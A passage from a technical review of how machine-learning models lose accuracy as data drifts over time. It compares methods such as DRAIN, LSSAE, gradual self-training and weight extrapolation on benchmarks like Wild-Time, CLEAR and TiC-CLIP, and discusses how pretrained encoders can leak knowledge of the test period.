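- $z^v_t$ is how labels relate to content in period $t$.

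Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory, learn how $z^w_t$ and $z^v_t$ change from one period to the next. During training, a decoder must rebuild each image from $z^c$ and $z^w_t$, which encourages the model to separate the digit from its rotation. To classify an image from a later period, LSSAE extracts $z^c$ from the image, extrapolates $z^v_t$ to that period, and gives both to the classifier.

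*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduces DRAIN, a method that predicts the next classifier's weights directly. A recurrent network takes the previous classifier's weights, combines them with its memory and produces the weights for the current period. Training adjusts the network until these weights classify that period's examples well. After the last training period, the network runs for one more step and outputs a classifier for a period it has no data from. For the rotating boundary, it would have to learn to add 10° to the last angle. DRAIN also adds a fraction of the recent classifiers' weights to those of each new classifier, to preserve what was learned from older periods. Without this addition, the error on rotating digits rose from 7.5% to 10.3%.

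LSSAE and DRAIN move from one period to the next in whole steps. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024) presents Koodos, which models how the weights change in continuous time. It uses a Koopman operator, a way of describing complicated movement as linear movement in suitable coordinates $z$. If $K$ is the learned matrix, then

$$z(t+s) = e^{Ks}\, z(t).$$

For the rotating boundary, suitable coordinates are $(\cos a, \sin a)$, where $a$ is the angle. Each turn of 10° multiplies them by the same matrix, and half a period multiplies them by the matrix for 5°. Because $s$ can have any length, the training periods don't need to be evenly spaced. This would suit collections with gaps, such as the Android malware collection, which has no data for 2015.

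*FreKoo++* (2026) uses the complex eigenvalues of a Koopman representation to separate patterns by frequency and by how long they last. An eigenvalue $r + i\omega$ represents a cycle of length $2\pi/\omega$ that grows or fades at rate $r$. Recurring fashions could in principle appear as such cycles. But the 84 years of portraits in *Wild-Time* would contain only two or three repetitions of a cycle lasting several decades, which is not much to learn from.

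### Results on rotating digits

Researchers often test these methods on handwritten digits that they rotate a little further in each period. The table gives accuracy on the test rotations. For gradual self-training, ERM means ordinary training on the labelled digits alone.

| Method | Test | ERM | Method | Uses unlabelled test-period data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 55° to 60°, with labels only up to 5° | 31.9% | 87.9% | Yes |
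| GI | Next rotation | 81.4% | 92.3% | No |
| DRAIN | Next rotation | 81.4% | 92.5% | No |
| LSSAE | Last third of a half-turn | 43.6% | 46.4% | No |

Every method beat ERM, but ERM is a weak baseline here because it doesn't use the order of the rotations. In the GI experiment, fine-tuning on each rotation in turn, without forecasting, reached 89.9% and achieved more than three quarters of GI's gain over ERM.

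LSSAE had a harder test than GI and DRAIN. Qin and colleagues trained on the first half of the rotations, used the next sixth to choose settings, and tested on the last third, several steps beyond the training data. The gain fell to 2.8 points, even though the rotation was perfectly regular. Success one step ahead is therefore weak evidence that a method will work several steps ahead, and most *Wild-Time* tasks test models on at least three later periods.

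### Results on real data

Nasery et al. and Bai et al. also tested their methods on real records. The table gives the error in the next period, as the percentage of wrong labels in the first three rows and the mean absolute error of a predicted number in the last two. Bai et al. took most of the earlier methods' scores from Nasery et al.

| Dataset | ERM | Fine-tuning | GI | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
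| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 27.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Energy use of appliances | 10.2 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Fine-tuning doesn't explain the large gain on electricity demand, but much of it comes from giving the network the date as an input. When Nasery and colleagues trained their time-aware network by ERM, without the GI term, the error was 18.5%, so the date accounts for 4.5 of the 6.1 points that GI gained. On house prices, fine-tuning did almost as well as GI.

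ERM did best and DRAIN worst at predicting the popularity of online news. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of strong drift in the dataset. That is reasonable, but it means that looking for a trend where there is none made DRAIN 4.5 points worse. A user who doesn't know in advance whether the data has a trend takes this risk. Bai and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, DRAIN has lower error than fine-tuning, which has lower error than ERM. The news results are in the opposite order, so the assumptions must fail on that dataset.

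For the yearbook portraits, the gains from self-training depend on which unlabelled portraits it uses and in what order. Kumar and colleagues used labels only for the first 2,000 portraits, from 1905 to 1935. The next 14,000, up to 1969, had no labels, and neither did the 2,000 test portraits, from 1969 to 1973. A classifier trained on the labelled portraits classified 75.3% of the test portraits correctly. Self-training on the test portraits alone raised this to 76.9%, self-training on all the unlabelled portraits in one pool raised it to 78.9%, and self-training on them in date order raised it to 83.8%.

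The last two results come from the same images, so using them in order added about 5 points, although the pooled result is uncertain by about 3. This is good evidence that the portraits change slowly enough for a classifier to follow, but not that a classifier can forecast the change, since the method had the unlabeled faces from 1969 to 1973. The baseline was also unusually poor because it had no labels from the 34 years before the test.

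Without data from the test years, the gain was much smaller. Qin and colleagues divided the portraits into 34 periods and tested on the last third. LSSAE classified 89.1% correctly and ERM 87.8%. MTL, which handles shifts between domains but ignores their order, reached 89.0%, so modelling the direction of change added almost nothing. LSSAE's lead was larger on images from a fixed traffic camera, where it scored 70.6% against 66.3% for ERM and 69.2% for the best method that ignores order. On power-supply records, it led ERM by only 0.1 points.

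### Extrapolating weights on Wild-Time

With the models that they updated year by year on four *Wild-Time* datasets, Madaan and colleagues also tested the simplest kind of extrapolation. They continued the latest change in the weights in a straight line:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

The step size $\alpha$ came from a search that used past data only. The table gives average accuracy on the following years.

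| Model | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all years so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Latest fine-tuned model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Extrapolated model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

Extrapolation did worse than the latest model on all four datasets, by 4 to 20 points. The satellite score is doubtful because the published worst-period accuracy, 14.7%, is higher than the average. The gaps on the portraits and paper titles are several times the spread between runs, and the gap on the headlines is a little over twice the spread.

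A better step size probably wouldn't have made the method work. For a news-summarisation task, Madaan and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using future data, which a real user wouldn't have. The best value kept changing and was often below one or even negative. A negative value moves the weights back in the direction they came from.

Extrapolating a neural network's weights can be unreliable because different weights can compute the same function. Two hidden units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's predictions. The difference between two networks' weights may therefore not reflect any change in what they compute. A linear model has only one correct set of weights, so its past weights are comparable. In a simulation by Madaan and colleagues, where the true relation between inputs and outputs changed smoothly over time, extrapolation worked well for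 a linear model but was unreliable for a small neural network.

Starting each year's training from the previous year's weights keeps the networks comparable, and Madaan and colleagues found that extrapolation depends on this. But weights also tend to grow with continued training even if the data doesn't change, and extrapolation may continue this growth as if it were a trend in the data. Shrinking a small language model's latest weights by about 4% slightly improved its predictions on later news. On *Wild-Time*, shrinking the weights changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

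Madaan and colleagues didn't run GI, DRAIN or Koodos on *Wild-Time*, so their comparison doesn't show how well these methods would do there. They considered the methods impractical for large networks. DRAIN's weight generator, for example, grows in proportion to the number of weights it produces. If its last hidden layer had 100 units, it would need about 100 million weights to produce a classifier with one million. With yearly data, such a generator would also have very few examples to learn from, only seven for the headlines. Bai and colleagues suggest generating only the last few layers, which would make the generator smaller but wouldn't give it more periods to learn from.

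Madaan and colleagues also discuss Time Vectors, a method by Nylund, Gururangan and Smith that did extrapolate language models successfully. It used unlabelled text from the future and labelled future examples to choose its settings, so it solved an easier problem.

Newer methods reduce the number of weights that have to change. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* presents one called LoTiC and compares it with eight others on six datasets, including the *Wild-Time* portraits, headlines and paper titles. The other methods include ERM, fine-tuning and two recent methods for pretrained networks, PromptTDG and temporal experts averaging. To reduce the computation that older trend methods need, the researchers apply them only to LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product adjusts a large network. This largely resolves the objection about computation. Using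 adapters doesn't by itself make the weights unique, because $(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA$ for any invertible matrix $M$. LoTiC's developers ran the comparison, so it isn't independent.

### What must be assumed about smoothness

Qin and colleagues assume that neighbouring periods are never more than a distance $\epsilon$ apart, and Nasery and colleagues that the drift is "not too high". On its own, a limit on the size of each step is an argument for using the latest model rather than extrapolating. Suppose we know only that the boundary turns by at most 10° per period, in either direction. If it is now at 40°, it could be between 30° and 50° in the next period. The latest model would then be wrong on at most 5.6% of the points, while a model extrapolated to 50° could be wrong on 11.1%.

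Extrapolation needs the step itself to be steady. If $a_t$ is the angle in period $t$, one way to state this is

$$|a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}| \le \kappa,$$

which means that each turn differs from the one before by at most $\kappa$. With exact estimates, continuing the last turn for $h$ periods then misses the true angle by at most $\kappa\,h(h+1)/2$. For $\kappa = 2°$, this is 2° after one period and 30° after five, or an error of 1.1% and 16.7%. Even a fairly steady trend supports only a short forecast. Nasery and colleagues aim only at the near future anyway, because they have in mind models that organisations retrain periodically.

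An abrupt change breaks both conditions. In one of Qin and colleagues' artificial datasets, the labels switch places from the sixth period on. Their method, LSSAE, scored 60.8% and ERM scored 61.5%. Qin and colleagues suspect that LSSAE can't handle a sudden change in the labels.

Gradual self-training doesn't need a steady direction, but its guarantee needs several other conditions. Kumar and colleagues assume that in every period some linear classifier separates most examples with a margin, a minimum distance between the examples and the boundary. They also assume that the share of each label stays the same and that no example within a class has to move further than $\rho$ to turn one period's distribution into the next. If the margin is $1/R$ and $\rho$ is smaller than it, one step of self-training from distribution $P$ to $Q$ gives

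$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error},$$

where $L$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that is never below the error rate, and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier can reach on $Q$. If the examples move by half the margin, the old loss can grow fourfold in one step. Even for tiny movements it can double. A classifier that starts with a loss of 1% has no useful guarantee after six steps, because the bound is then above 100%. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially, so a cleverer proof can't remove the problem without stronger assumptions.

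An idealised version of self-training keeps the best possible classifier as the data changes if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the centres move slowly compared with the distance between them, and unlabelled data is unlimited.

Shorter periods make the shift from one period to the next smaller but add steps, and each step can multiply the errors. *Wild-Time*'s yearly periods are one possible compromise. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) runs gradual self-training on the portraits and three other datasets, varying the number of periods and the number of unlabelled images in each period.

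The limit on how far an example may move also excludes some changes that look slow. Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly turning digits with a mixture in which a growing share was rotated by almost 60° and the rest hardly at all. The mixture changed only a little in each period, but every digit that changed made a large jump. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, about the same as adapting directly to the final digits (33.0%). The method can follow what data-stream research calls incremental drift, but not "gradual" drift, in which a new distribution slowly replaces an old one.

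The *Wild-Time* datasets fit these assumptions to different degrees. In the portraits, the shares of boys and girls hardly change and fashions move slowly, but smiles shrank in the 1960s, which shows that a trend can reverse. The mix of subjects among the paper titles changes, which breaks the condition on label shares. The hospital's switch of diagnosis codes did not continue an earlier trend. For headlines, a model could perhaps extrapolate a steady drift in style, but not the new names that will appear in next year's news.

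Past data can show whether extrapolation would have worked before. At each earlier cut-off, a user can compare the extrapolated model with the latest model available then, testing both on the period that followed, and extrapolate now only if doing so consistently helped. The trend could still reverse next year, and seven years of headlines would provide only five cut-offs to test.

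## Do pretrained models and different architectures lose accuracy more slowly?

Pretrained models are often more accurate on later data, but there is little evidence that they lose accuracy more slowly than other models that start at the same level. The same is true of particular architectures. The broadest comparison is by Holzinger and Colletti, who tested about 20 models on each of three datasets. They trained every model on all the data up to a series of cut-offs and tested it on every period. They conclude that the models with the highest accuracy on their own period lose accuracy fastest, and that frozen encoders are less accurate but lose accuracy more slowly, though their results support this less well than it first appears.

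### Twenty-one networks on the portraits

Holzinger and Colletti trained four kinds of network, each in three sizes, from scratch on the yearbook portraits. A multilayer perceptron treats the pixels as a list of numbers and has no built-in information about which are neighbours. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns across the whole picture. A residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to combine.

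The other nine networks are frozen encoders that other researchers pretrained on large image collections. Their weights stay fixed, and only a linear classifier on top is trained on the portraits. CLIP was pretrained on images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels, and ConvNeXt on the labelled photographs in ImageNet.

The table shows averages over five training runs for 14 of the 21 networks. The loss, or decay, is the average accuracy on the last training year minus the average on all later years. The last column divides the loss by the network's lead over random guessing, which is its own-year accuracy minus 50%.

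| Network | Own year | Later years | Loss in points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Residual, small | 87.3 | 75.0 | 12.3 | 33% |
| Convolutional, small | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
| Perceptron, medium | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 36% |
| Perceptron, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
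| Vision transformer, small | 74.2 | 64.6 | 9.6 | 40% |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| EVA02, frozen | 72.7 | 63.4 | 9.3 | 41% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.8 | 44% |
| Perceptron, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, large | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti explain the pattern by inductive bias, the assumptions built into an architecture. In their view, convolutional networks are good at finding small details that separate boys from girls in a given period, and these details are the first to stop being useful when fashions change. The small perceptron lacks this bias, finds only coarse cues, and loses the least accuracy.

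### Do sharper models age faster?

The larger perceptrons don't fit this explanation. Their architecture is no more specialized for images than the small one's, yet they lose over 12 points, as much as the small convolutional and residual networks. Like those networks, they start at about 85% to 87% accuracy.

The other networks that start with similar accuracy also lose similar amounts. The small vision transformer and the frozen CLIP, EVA02 and DINOv2 encoders all start between 72% and 74% and lose between 9.1 and 9.8 points. The transformer was trained only on the portraits and the encoders were pretrained on huge collections, but this made almost no difference to how much accuracy they lost. ConvNeXt is the only exception among the frozen encoders, because it starts at about 80% and loses no more than the ones that start around 73%.

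A network that starts near 50% accuracy can't lose much, because random guessing is right about half the time on this task. DINOv3 starts only 15.8 points above chance and loses half of that lead, while the large convolutional network loses a third of its lead. The order reverses again when we compare error rates. The convolutional network's error rate almost triples, from 7.3% to 21%, while DINOv3's rises by less than a quarter. Whether more accurate models lose accuracy faster therefore depends on the measure, unless the models start at the same accuracy. A user choosing between these networks mostly needs accuracy on later years, and the large convolutional network is the most accurate on those.

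The decay also penalises networks that learn a lot from additional data. Suppose the data doesn't change over three periods, and a network scores 60% on every period when trained on the first, 75% when trained on the first two and 90% when trained on all three. Its accuracy on the latest period it was trained on averages 75%. Its three scores on later periods are 60%, 60% and 75%, which average 65%, so its decay is 10 points even though no trained model got worse over time. A network that scores 65% however much data it is trained on has the same average on later periods but no decay.

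Results for individual cut-offs avoid this problem, and Holzinger and Colletti report them for four cut-offs. Averaged over the four, the convolutional networks lose 3.3 points and the frozen encoders 3.2, compared with 13.3 and 9.1 in the full matrix. Four of the 104 cut-offs are a small sample, but they suggest that much of the gap in the full matrix comes from how the decay weights the cut-offs.

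The cut-off in 1944 is the most informative of the four, because the networks had learned the task by then and still had nearly 70 years of change ahead of them. Here the frozen encoders did worse on both counts:

| Trained through 1944 | Accuracy on 1944 | Later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 97.1 | 80.2 | 16.8 |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 96.3 | 78.5 | 17.8 |
| Convolutional, small | 95.0 | 79.1 | 15.9 |
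| CLIP, frozen | 94.3 | 69.9 | 24.5 |
| Perceptron, medium | 93.4 | 77.6 | 15.9 |
| EVA02, frozen | 93.1 | 67.9 | 25.2 |

CLIP and EVA02 started at about the same accuracy as the small convolutional network and the medium perceptron but lost 8 or 9 points more. This may be because a large encoder has features for most things in a photograph, including hairstyles, and the classifier on top learns which ones to use only from portraits taken before 1945. If hairstyle separates the sexes well in those portraits, the classifier will rely on it, even if the encoder also has good features for faces.

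The frozen encoders also had oddly low accuracy on many other years. With training data through 2012, the classifier on DINOv3 was right on only 71% of the 2012 portraits, while the large convolutional network was right on 93%. Tiny grey portraits are very different from the photographs these encoders learned from. A single linear classifier also has to handle every decade at once, and it may have needed more passes through the data than the fixed number allowed. The results for these particular classifiers may therefore underrate pretraining for portraits in general.

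Holzinger and Colletti also use saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. When the training data runs through 1970 instead of 1950, the large convolutional network's sensitivity narrows from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. The large perceptron is sensitive to the whole picture, including the background. They take this as a sign that the convolutional network depends on details specific to the period. But apart from make-up and glasses, eyes change less with fashion than hair does, and the large perceptron loses nearly as many points of accuracy as the convolutional network. Measuring accuracy with the eyes or the hair covered would be a better test.

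They acknowledge that the families aren't matched in capacity and that they ran no significance tests. Capacity alone doesn't explain the results. The large vision transformer has about 30 times as many parameters as the small one, but it is less accurate and its accuracy drops less.

### Reviews and paper abstracts

The second dataset contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years. The models predict the number of stars from the text. Holzinger and Colletti compute the squared error separately for each star rating and average the five results, so the many five-star reviews don't dominate the score. Lower scores are better, and always predicting three stars would score 2.0.

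| Model | Own half-year | Later half-years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Medium word-averaging network | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |

The pattern is more convincing on the reviews than on the portraits because no model's accuracy is near chance. The recurrent networks fit the reviews closely and lost the most accuracy, while the word-averaging network, which ignores word order, fit them less well and lost less. The small transformer is an exception. It fit the reviews as closely as the recurrent networks, lost about as much as the much less accurate RoBERTa encoder, and had the lowest error of all 19 models on later reviews.

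Holzinger and Colletti write that the models that fit the reviews best end up among the least accurate on reviews far enough in the future. This is true of the recurrent networks when they were trained only on the first half of 2014. Their average error on later reviews was 1.10, compared with 0.99 for the word-averaging networks. With training through the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks already had the lower error, 0.79 compared with 0.82, and by 2020 the errors were 0.72 and 0.80. The recurrent networks' higher error with only half a year of data may have been due to having too few reviews as much as to the reviews' age.

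More accurate models didn't lose accuracy faster on the third dataset, which has arXiv titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025 in seven subject categories. Accuracy here means AUC averaged over the categories. All the trained models averaged between about 97% and 98% on the year they were trained on and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later years. Most frozen encoders lost about the same. The two that lost the most, DeBERTa-v3 with 6.5 points and ELECTRA with 7.3, were also the least accurate to begin with.

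DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on reviews but one of the two least steady on abstracts, so steadiness doesn't depend on the encoder alone. DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA were both pretrained to spot words that had been replaced, which may leave less information about a document's topic in the single summary that the classifier receives.

A fall in AUC from 97.6% to 94.9% is also larger than it sounds, because it more than doubles the share of pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order. The task is also much easier than the one in *Wild-Time*, which has 172 categories and gives the model only the title.

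The experiments on these two datasets compare larger and smaller classifiers on top of pretrained features, not models with and without pretraining. Even the text models "trained from scratch" take their input features from a frozen RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, because each period had too few examples to train a text encoder.

### Features from the earliest photographs

*CLEAR* is a better test of pretraining, because its network was pretrained on photographs older than all the labelled ones. Lin and colleagues trained the network only on the 700,000 unlabelled photographs in the earliest bucket, using momentum contrast, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph among many others. They then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on its features with labelled photographs from the ten later buckets.

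The best network without pretraining reached 78.8% accuracy on the next bucket under the streaming protocol, and a simple classifier on the pretrained features reached 91.1%. This gain is larger than any continual-learning method achieved. It can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the networks without pretraining were ResNet-18s and the pretrained features came from a larger network. The pretrained network was also trained on over 200 times as many photographs as there are labelled photographs in a bucket.

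With pretraining, accuracy also fell less from one bucket to the next, by 0.5 to 1.2 points instead of 1.7 to 2.8. But errors grew by about the same proportion. Under the random split, which leaves less data for training than the streaming protocol, the best network without pretraining was wrong on 22.2% of photographs from its own bucket and 24.3% from the next, an increase of about 10%. With pretrained features, the error rate was about 8.4%, so another 0.5 to 1.2 points raised it by 6% to 14%. Pretraining made the classifiers much more accurate from the start, but it isn't clear that it also slowed the proportional growth in their errors.

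The features lost very little of their usefulness over time. Classifiers trained on new labels were about as accurate on the last buckets as on the first, even though the network underneath had seen only the oldest photographs. The drop in accuracy from 90% to 82% without new labels therefore came mostly from the small classifier, which is easy to replace. This result covers ten years of photographs and ten familiar kinds of object, and it may not hold for an encoder that has to recognise something that didn't exist when it was trained.

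### Old image–text models on newer pictures

CLIP has trouble with content newer than its training data. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) dated 12.7 billion captioned images by when they first appeared in Common Crawl. They used each year's pairs to build tests in which a model has to match 4,000 images to their captions without training on the task. OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate on pairs from 2021 and 2022 than models from OpenCLIP, an open collection of similar networks trained on newer data.

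The gap was much wider for captions that mention Covid, and it almost disappeared for images from Flickr. The older models lost only about 1% when naming common objects. They lost more on motor vehicles, although the paper gives the figure as 4% in one place and 7% in another. An old model can therefore be nearly up to date on some subjects and clearly out of date on others. The usual robustness tests, which use sketches and unusual views of familiar objects, did not show this at all, and OpenAI's models even scored slightly higher on them.

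Garg and colleagues found that OpenAI's models did worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016, while OpenCLIP's newer models kept their accuracy. The models also differ in their training data sources, but a general difference in quality would show up in both periods. The newer models might also have trained on some of the test pairs, but the trends stayed the same when Garg and colleagues retrained models without those pairs.

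They then trained their own models year by year from 2016 to 2022. Retraining from scratch gets more expensive as data accumulates. If each year's update costs $C$, and retraining on $t$ years of data costs $tC$, then over $T$ years

$$\text{updating} = TC, \qquad \text{retraining} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C.$$

Over seven years, retraining takes four times as much compute ($28C$ against $7C$). The table compares the methods on about a billion image–caption pairs. "Objects" is the final model's accuracy on ImageNet, and the other scores are for matching images to captions.

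| Method | Compute | Objects | Older years | Own year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update on new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Update, replaying all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| The same with longer training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retrain from scratch each year | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

With somewhat longer training, updating with replay almost matches retraining while using about a third of the compute. On later years, all four methods score within 0.7 points of each other, so neither replaying old pictures nor starting from scratch keeps a model accurate for much longer. Old pictures did improve accuracy on later years for two smaller collections, by 3.9 points on Flickr and 5.9 on Reddit. The models made more passes through less data there, so extra examples helped more.

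All the models lost about 16 or 17 points of accuracy on later years. As with the portraits, part of this drop arises because the average gives heavy weight to the earliest, least trained models.

### Updating language models

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to language models and much shorter time steps, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained a three-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month. In the larger runs, they then trained it on about 2.9 billion more tokens from each later month.

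If each monthly update draws equally on every month seen so far, only about 1% of the text in the hundredth update is new. Li and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned the current month poorly. If half the text is instead reserved for the new month, the older months split the other half, so by the 101st month each of the 100 older months supplies 0.5% of the text.

A model updated with this mixture and a learning rate that started lower each month performed nearly as well as a series of seven models retrained roughly every two years. The retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the updated model. Methods that limited changes to the weights or outputs didn't prevent enough forgetting.

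This test measures how well a model predicts text from all the months, most of which are in the model's past, so models that remember older text score better. The results show that updating can replace much of the retraining, but not that an updated model will stay accurate for longer once the updates stop. The best amount of old text to replay also depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with documentation for NumPy, an established library for numerical computing. It could hurt on programming questions and on documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library that changes faster.

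### How fast language models go out of date

The most direct measurement of ageing in language models is in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, from October 2026. Its researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each year of three large web collections and tested it on every year. All the models had 411 million parameters and learned from 8.2 billion tokens. Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$. The excess loss,

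$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

is how much worse the model does than one trained on the test year itself.

Comparing the older model with an up-to-date one controls for the difficulty of the test year, as the temporal transfer ratio does for *Wild-Time*. Here the two models also have the same size and amount of training data, unlike in the satellite image comparison. By this measure, all three collections showed the smooth decline described earlier, which is steeper when the model is older than the text. General language models therefore do go out of date, and a larger or better reference model can't explain the decline.

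Some of the change comes from the web archive rather than from what people wrote. In 2017, Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The test also used only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models go out of date more slowly.

A further experiment compared pretraining on all past years with pretraining on only the last five. Using only the last five years usually gave better predictions for the next year on general web pages and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for arXiv papers. The option that did better in the most recent year was the better choice 97% of the time. For web pages, the option that did better five years earlier was the better choice only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

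### When the encoder has already seen the future

Most pretrained encoders are newer than the test data in these benchmarks. Suppose a researcher in 2022 takes an encoder from 2021, trains a classifier on headlines up to 2015 and tests it on headlines up to 2018. The encoder was pretrained on text about the events of 2016 to 2018, so nobody could have built this model in 2015. Its accuracy on headlines from 2018 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model built today will do in three years, when both its encoder and its labels will be out of date.

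*Wild-Time* itself has this leakage. Its headline classifier uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT from 2019, and BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia in about 2018. The classifier still lost 9 points on the later headlines, and a model with an encoder from 2015 might well have lost more.

The same doubt applies to the small losses on paper abstracts. Holzinger and Colletti note that the encoder had learned the vocabulary before any of the classifiers were trained. A classifier "trained through 2000" reads its abstracts through an encoder from 2019, which had already learned to associate "deep learning" with computing. Their accuracy matrix allows a partial check, because if leakage raises the accuracy of the old classifiers, that accuracy should fall faster on papers from after 2019.

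Recent language models make the problem worse, because they may have seen the test examples together with the answers. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* includes the paper titles from *Wild-Time* among its 12 tests. The titles end in 2022, and arXiv's public pages show each one next to its category, which is the answer. Two of the tested models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, came out in 2024 and 2025. Qwen3 overtook Llama as the titles became more recent. Since both models are newer than all the titles, this must come from differences in the titles or in what the two models had learned about them, not from either model being out of date.

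Pretraining on data from later years, without labels, doesn't always help much. The encoders in the portrait experiment had learned from modern image collections, which surely include people with hairstyles from after 1944. But CLIP and EVA02 lost more accuracy after the 1944 cut-off than networks trained only on the old portraits.

Leakage can also enter through the choice of test data. *CLEAR*'s frozen network avoids leakage from later training data because it learned only from the earliest bucket. But CLIP, a model from 2021, chose the candidates for the labelled images. Crowd workers removed CLIP's mistakes, which were about 20% of the candidates according to Lin and colleagues, but couldn't restore the images it had missed. *CLEAR* would therefore be a poor test of how well CLIP handles change.

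Garg and colleagues found some evidence that filtering training data with CLIP favours older images. A popular CLIP-based filter kept a larger share of old images than of new ones, while simple rules about language and image size didn't. They also report that models trained on the CLIP-filtered data were over 5% worse at matching images to captions. However, in their table of models updated year by year, those trained on the filtered data are ahead by 6 to 19 points, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

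### What a clean test would need

A clean test needs an encoder trained only on data from before the cut-off, and the same rule applies to everything that shaped that data. Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter because its classifier had been trained on pages from all the months. They also removed duplicates only within each month and chose their training settings using only the first ten updates.

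Researchers would have to vary both the age of the encoder and the age of the labels to separate their effects. For the *Wild-Time* headlines, they could pretrain two encoders of the same size on the same amount of text, one on text up to 2015 and the other on text up to 2018. They would then train two classifiers on each encoder, one with headlines up to 2015 and the other with the same number of headlines up to 2018, and test all four on held-out headlines from 2018. The difference between the two encoders with old labels would show how much leakage helps. Comparing the two sets of labels on the old encoder would show how much accuracy a new classifier can recover without pretraining the encoder again.

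*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* trains yearly language models, which shows that pretraining encoders for such a test is feasible, at least at a modest size. The pretraining text would have to exclude the headlines. To find out whether pretraining slows the loss of accuracy, the test would also need a network without pretraining that is equally accurate before the cut-off. This may be hard to get for headlines, because a network trained only on some 40,000 of them is unlikely to match a pretrained one. One way to match their initial accuracy would be to weaken the pretrained model, for example by giving it fewer labels.
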